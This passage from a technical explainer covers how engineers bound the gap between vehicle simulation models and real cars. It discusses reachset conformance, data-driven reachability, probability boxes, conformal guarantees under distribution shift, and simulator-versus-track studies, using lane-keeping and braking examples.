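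Missing physics is harder to notice, because fitted parameters can partly make up for it. Engineers may adjust the tyre stiffness until a model without road slope matches one test route, but the model may then mispredict the next. They can still bound the resulting error if they can show that one real step never differs from the simulated step by more than η. For a system whose runs converge by a factor L per step, the real and simulated runs stay within η/(1 − L) of each other. For the lane-keeping car, with L = 0.8, an error of 1 cm per step adds at most 5 cm to the offset, as with accidental variation. If L were 1.1, the added offset could reach 11.6 m in 50 steps.

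### Enlarging the model until it contains the measurements

A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce, at every time and for every start and input. If the model's reachable sets then miss the unsafe set, so do the real system's. To build such a model, engineers start with ordinary equations, add uncertain quantities w with limits, and choose the limits by solving

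minimise the total size of the reachable sets, so that every measured output lies inside its set

For the lane-keeping car, the model could be e[k+1] = 0.8 e[k] + w[k], with w between −α and α. After k steps, its reachable set extends 5α(1 − 0.8^k) to either side of the predicted offset. If a real car is 0.12 m from the prediction after one step, α has to be at least 0.12. A deviation of 0.30 m after five steps requires an α of only 0.09. If no other measurement requires a larger α, then α is 0.12 and the reachable set at late steps extends 0.6 m to either side of the lane centre. This is within the car's lane limit of 0.85 m, so the model is safe.

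Uncertainty can also enter through the parameters or the inputs. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) compares this with the older practice of adding an error only to the output. On four simulated systems, the older method's reachable sets were almost twice as large on average, and in some cases they still missed new measurements.

#### Brakes on a test bench

Lützow and colleagues applied the method to eight braking runs with different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. No single deterministic model fitted well. When they fitted one model to six of the runs together, its mean squared pressure error was 8 to 16 times as large as that of models fitted to each run separately. They then added uncertainty limits to the joint model, wide enough to contain all six runs, and the resulting model also contained the other two.

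The formal guarantee is much weaker than this sounds. With n independent test runs and d fitted limits, the probability of containing a new run is, on average over data sets, at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

The brake model has six limits and six runs, so the bound is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Even that is optimistic, because the same six runs were also used to develop the underlying equations. A model with six limits needs 208 runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. Lützow and colleagues say that useful guarantees would need many more tests and different braking commands, since all eight runs used the same command. The runs also used the same disc and pads, so the data contain no variation between cars.

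A change to the software can invalidate the model. When Lützow and colleagues doubled one of the pressure controller's gains, the measured pressure rose faster and left the old reachable sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the run. They updated the model with one new run, requiring the new uncertainty set to contain the old one scaled by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 keeps the whole old set, and setting λ = 0 starts again from the new data. They chose 0.99 because a single run is too little to replace the old data. If no new run exists yet, engineers can enlarge the limits by judgement, but the researchers state that this gives no statistical guarantee.

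They also prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, including parts in a feedback loop. Suppose a car has five subsystems with four variants each. Testing every complete car would take 1,024 analyses, while testing the parts separately takes 20. The limits of all the parts count towards d, and each part's test inputs must resemble those it will receive in the car. A supplier who tests brakes only with gentle commands does not meet this condition if the driving software brakes hard.

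#### A research vehicle

Lützow and Althoff tested their method on EDGAR, an automated research vehicle in Munich. They chose the uncertainty limits from 84 short drives and checked them on 304 others. The reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements when the vehicle's dimensions were known, and 93.6% when the method also had to estimate the dimensions.

These are percentages of measurements, and each check drive had ten time steps. The 1.1% outside the sets is about 33 measurements, so up to 33 of the 304 drives, or 11%, may have left the sets at some point.

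The sets were also too wide to show that a car stays in its lane. To contain the data, the model had to allow position measurement errors of up to 2.8 m in one map direction and 1.8 m in the other. Tripling all the limits brought every measurement inside but allowed position errors of 8.5 m and 5.5 m. Lützow and Althoff attribute this to outliers and suggest removing them. That is reasonable if the positioning system failed at those moments, but a skid would also look like an outlier, so somebody has to check each one.

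#### Reachable sets and whole runs

Reachset conformance compares the model and the vehicle at each time separately, without requiring the model to reproduce a whole run. A real car might jump from one edge of the reachable set to the other in a single step, which the model could not do, and every measurement would still lie inside the set. Reachset conformance is enough to prove that the car never enters an unsafe set. A requirement such as "after drifting, the car returns to the centre within a second" links different times, so it needs trace conformance, under which the model can reproduce every measured sequence.

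*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) shows that both kinds of model come from similar optimisation problems. In one test, the "real" pendulum was 5% longer than the modelled one, a fixed error that the uncertainty limits had to account for. With five limits and 500 runs, the theory gives at least 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%. The researchers repeated the identification 2,400 times with 50 to 200 runs each. Coverage fell below the bound that should hold with 99% confidence five times, and up to 24 shortfalls would have been acceptable.

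Engineers often choose test manoeuvres to excite the vehicle strongly. The coverage then applies to such manoeuvres and not to ordinary driving.

### Keeping every model that fits the data

Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, avoid choosing a single model. In the linear case, the system is x[k+1] = A x[k] + B u[k] + w[k], with unknown matrices A and B, inputs u, and noise w within known limits. They collect the recorded states in a matrix X, the inputs in U and the states one step later in X⁺. The models consistent with the data are

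all (A, B) for which X⁺ = A X + B U + W, for some noise W within the limits

If the limits are right, the true model is one of these models. The method then applies all of them to the initial set, adds the noise, and repeats this at every step.

For the lane-keeping car, suppose an analyst knows only that e[k+1] = a e[k] + w[k] and that w is at most 0.05 m either way. In a first measurement, the car's offset moves from 0.50 m to 0.42 m, so a lies between 0.74 and 0.94. With a = 0.94, the long-run offset could be as large as 0.05/0.06 = 0.83 m. In a second measurement, the offset moves from −0.60 m to −0.45 m, so a lies between 0.67 and 0.83. Only values from 0.74 to 0.83 fit both measurements, which lowers the largest possible long-run offset to 0.30 m.

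The weak point is the noise limit, which the analyst may set too low. Here the true value of a is 0.8, and the two measurements have noise of 0.02 m and 0.03 m. If the analyst had assumed a limit of 0.02 m, no value of a would fit both measurements, and the mistake would be obvious. With a limit of 0.027 m, values from 0.786 to 0.795 fit, so the result looks precise but excludes the true value.

With several state variables, the sets can grow very quickly, as in the comparison where they became millions of times too large. A real car has one fixed model, but the step-by-step calculation allows a different one at every step. More data helped little in the same comparison. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* reports that going from 30 to 200 runs shrank the final sets by only 1.3% for one type of noise and 16% for another. Alanwar and colleagues offer a method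 that represents the consistent models more tightly but takes more computation. It also lets the user add facts such as known entries of A. For nonlinear systems, their approach needs a limit on how fast the motion can change from state to state.

Recorded positions contain measurement errors too. The matrix method's guarantee then requires a limit that depends on the unknown matrix A. The conformal method needs only a value r that the measurement error exceeds with probability at most p at any one time. It enlarges the initial set by r and every reachable set by another r. Over N steps, the coverage falls by at most (N + 1)p, which is about half a percentage point for 50 steps and p = 0.0001.

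### Probability boxes

Set-based methods represent all uncertainty as limits, so they cannot use the fact that large gusts are rarer than small ones. A probability box represents random variation as a distribution and lack of knowledge as a range. An engineer computes one with two nested loops. The outer loop picks a value for each fixed but unknown quantity from its range. The inner loop runs the simulator many times with random noise and records the resulting distribution. The box is the band between the lowest and highest of these distributions.

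If the lane-keeping car's delay is between 0 and 0.15 seconds, the probability that the car is more than 0.4 m from the lane centre at a late step is between 1.6% and 8.5%. Measuring the delay can narrow this range, but a longer simulation or a better averaging method cannot.

Engineers can also use the box to test for missing physics. If a real car is more than 0.4 m off centre 5% of the time, some delay in the range could explain it. But no delay in the range could explain a rate of 12%, which a standard deviation of 0.26 m would produce, so the model must be missing something. A common measure of the mismatch is the area between the measured distribution and the edge of the box, which is 2.2 cm in this example. Engineers may then widen the box by that distance.

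This correction works poorly for rare events. The widened box puts the probability of being outside the lane at no more than 0.04%, while the real car is outside 0.11% of the time. The area measures a typical difference in offset, and most of the data lies near the lane centre. A safety claim about the lane limit needs a comparison of the tails, where there are few real measurements.

### When road runs follow another distribution

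A coverage guarantee from conformal prediction applies to new runs from the simulator, but runs on the road have a somewhat different distribution. The total variation distance measures this difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, such as staying inside the reachable set. If the distance is at most 0.01 and 95% of simulated runs stay inside the set, then at least 94% of real runs do.

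To keep 95% on the road, the analyst has to aim higher in simulation. The table gives the fewest simulated runs for 95% confidence.

| Largest distance between simulator and road | Coverage needed in simulation | Fewest simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 74 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 149 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 299 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.05 | 100% | impossible |

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* builds this allowance into conformal prediction and extends it to a family of distance measures, each defined by a function f. If a share β of simulated runs stays inside the set and the distance is at most τ, the real share can be as low as the smallest z for which

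β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ τ

For total variation, f(z) = |z − 1|/2, and the answer is β − τ. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, f(z) = z ln z, and a value of 0.01 allows coverage to fall from 95% to 91.6%. A report that states a shift of 0.01 therefore also needs to name the measure.

#### Estimating the shift

The user has to supply τ and needs real runs to estimate it, because simulated runs contain no information about how real runs differ from them. The real runs must come from the conditions in which the vehicle will later be used.

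Comparing whole runs usually gives a distance that is too large to be useful. Suppose a slope pushes the real lane-keeping car 1 cm to the side at every step. This moves its average position by at most 5 cm, but the total variation distance between simulated and real runs is 0.28 after 50 steps and 0.89 after 1,000, because a longer run makes the push easier to detect. Comparing only the scores that conformal prediction uses, such as each run's largest distance from the lane centre, works better. For a set with one threshold, all that matters is the difference between simulated and real runs in the share of scores below the threshold.

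However, with a standard bound for comparing distributions, the analyst needs about 18,400 real runs to show with 95% confidence that the shares differ by at most 0.01 at every threshold, even if simulator and road agree perfectly. A direct test needs far fewer. If 49 real runs all stay inside the set, they establish 94% coverage with 95% confidence, without any simulation.

An estimated shift is therefore most useful when the analyst can apply it to many reachable sets. The analyst can also start from a claim and calculate the largest shift under which it would still hold. If 99.9% of simulated runs stay inside the set, the 95% claim holds for any shift up to 0.049, and engineers can discuss whether a larger shift is plausible.

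In either case, the real runs must represent the vehicles and conditions that the claim covers. For example, runs from one car in summer do not measure the shift for a fleet in winter.

### Simulated and real outcomes on a test track

Few studies have run the same scenarios in a simulator and with a real car. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital copy of a test site in California. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates halfway. Both the simulated car and the real one ran the Apollo driving software.

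The study simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario with a car and a pedestrian, using different timings. A version counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of them. The study then selected seven versions and ran them 23 times on a track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Version | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track |
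|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44 and 3.24 m |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 and 7.89 m |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48 and 14.38 m |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73 and 6.36 m |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85 and 8.50 m |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 and 9.00 m |

Five of the eight track runs of versions that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of the other versions, 14 were safe. Only 2% of the simulated runs had been unsafe, so the simulator was clearly good at finding tests worth running.

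The results are much weaker as evidence of safety. If the 15 runs are treated as independent, one failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose the versions deliberately, so the results do not estimate how often the car would fail in traffic. The real car stayed further from the dummy than the simulated car did in 11 of the 15 runs, but it came 3.9 m closer in another.

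Some of the gap came from the experiment, because a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out and the timing varied. Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths by their largest deviation in position or time, counting one metre and one second equally. The average deviation was between 5.1 and 10.9 between real and simulated paths, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 among the repeated simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

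With an upper limit on this deviation, an analyst could transfer a safety proof from simulation to the real car, provided the safety margin was larger than the limit. The margins here were too small, since the largest in any of the seven simulated versions was 3.45 m, less than the smallest average deviation. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

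### Comparing cheap and detailed simulators

More recent work has compared simulators with each other. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios once in a simple simulator and once in a detailed one. The simple simulators gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles and used basic equations of motion. The detailed ones, CARLA and BeamNG, modelled the vehicle's physics more fully. The two kinds gave the same result, safe or unsafe, in 78.5% of cases for the driving system Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX.

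Almost all of this agreement was on safe scenarios. Both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7% of cases, and the simple simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures seen in the detailed ones. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that a simple vehicle model is adequate, because most scenarios are easy and any reasonable model predicts their outcomes correctly.

Some of the disagreement may come from run-to-run variation rather than differences in detail. Each scenario ran only once in each simulator, and Amini and colleagues found that verdicts in CARLA and BeamNG can change when a test is repeated.

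SimFusion learns to predict from a scenario's settings whether a simple and a detailed simulator will agree. It uses the simple one when agreement is likely and the detailed one otherwise. In the same search time, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search using only the detailed simulator, and ran 31% fewer detailed simulations. All the failures it found also occurred in the detailed simulator.

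This is a good way to find failures, but a pass in the simple simulator is not reliable enough to support a safety claim. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the passing scenarios in the detailed simulator. In the emergency-braking study 20% failed, and in the FrenetiX study 16% did. Nobody ran the scenarios on a track, so the detailed simulators' error rate is unknown. Both driving systems already run on real research cars (EDGAR for FrenetiX), so researchers could measure that rate by repeating a random sample of the scenarios with those cars.
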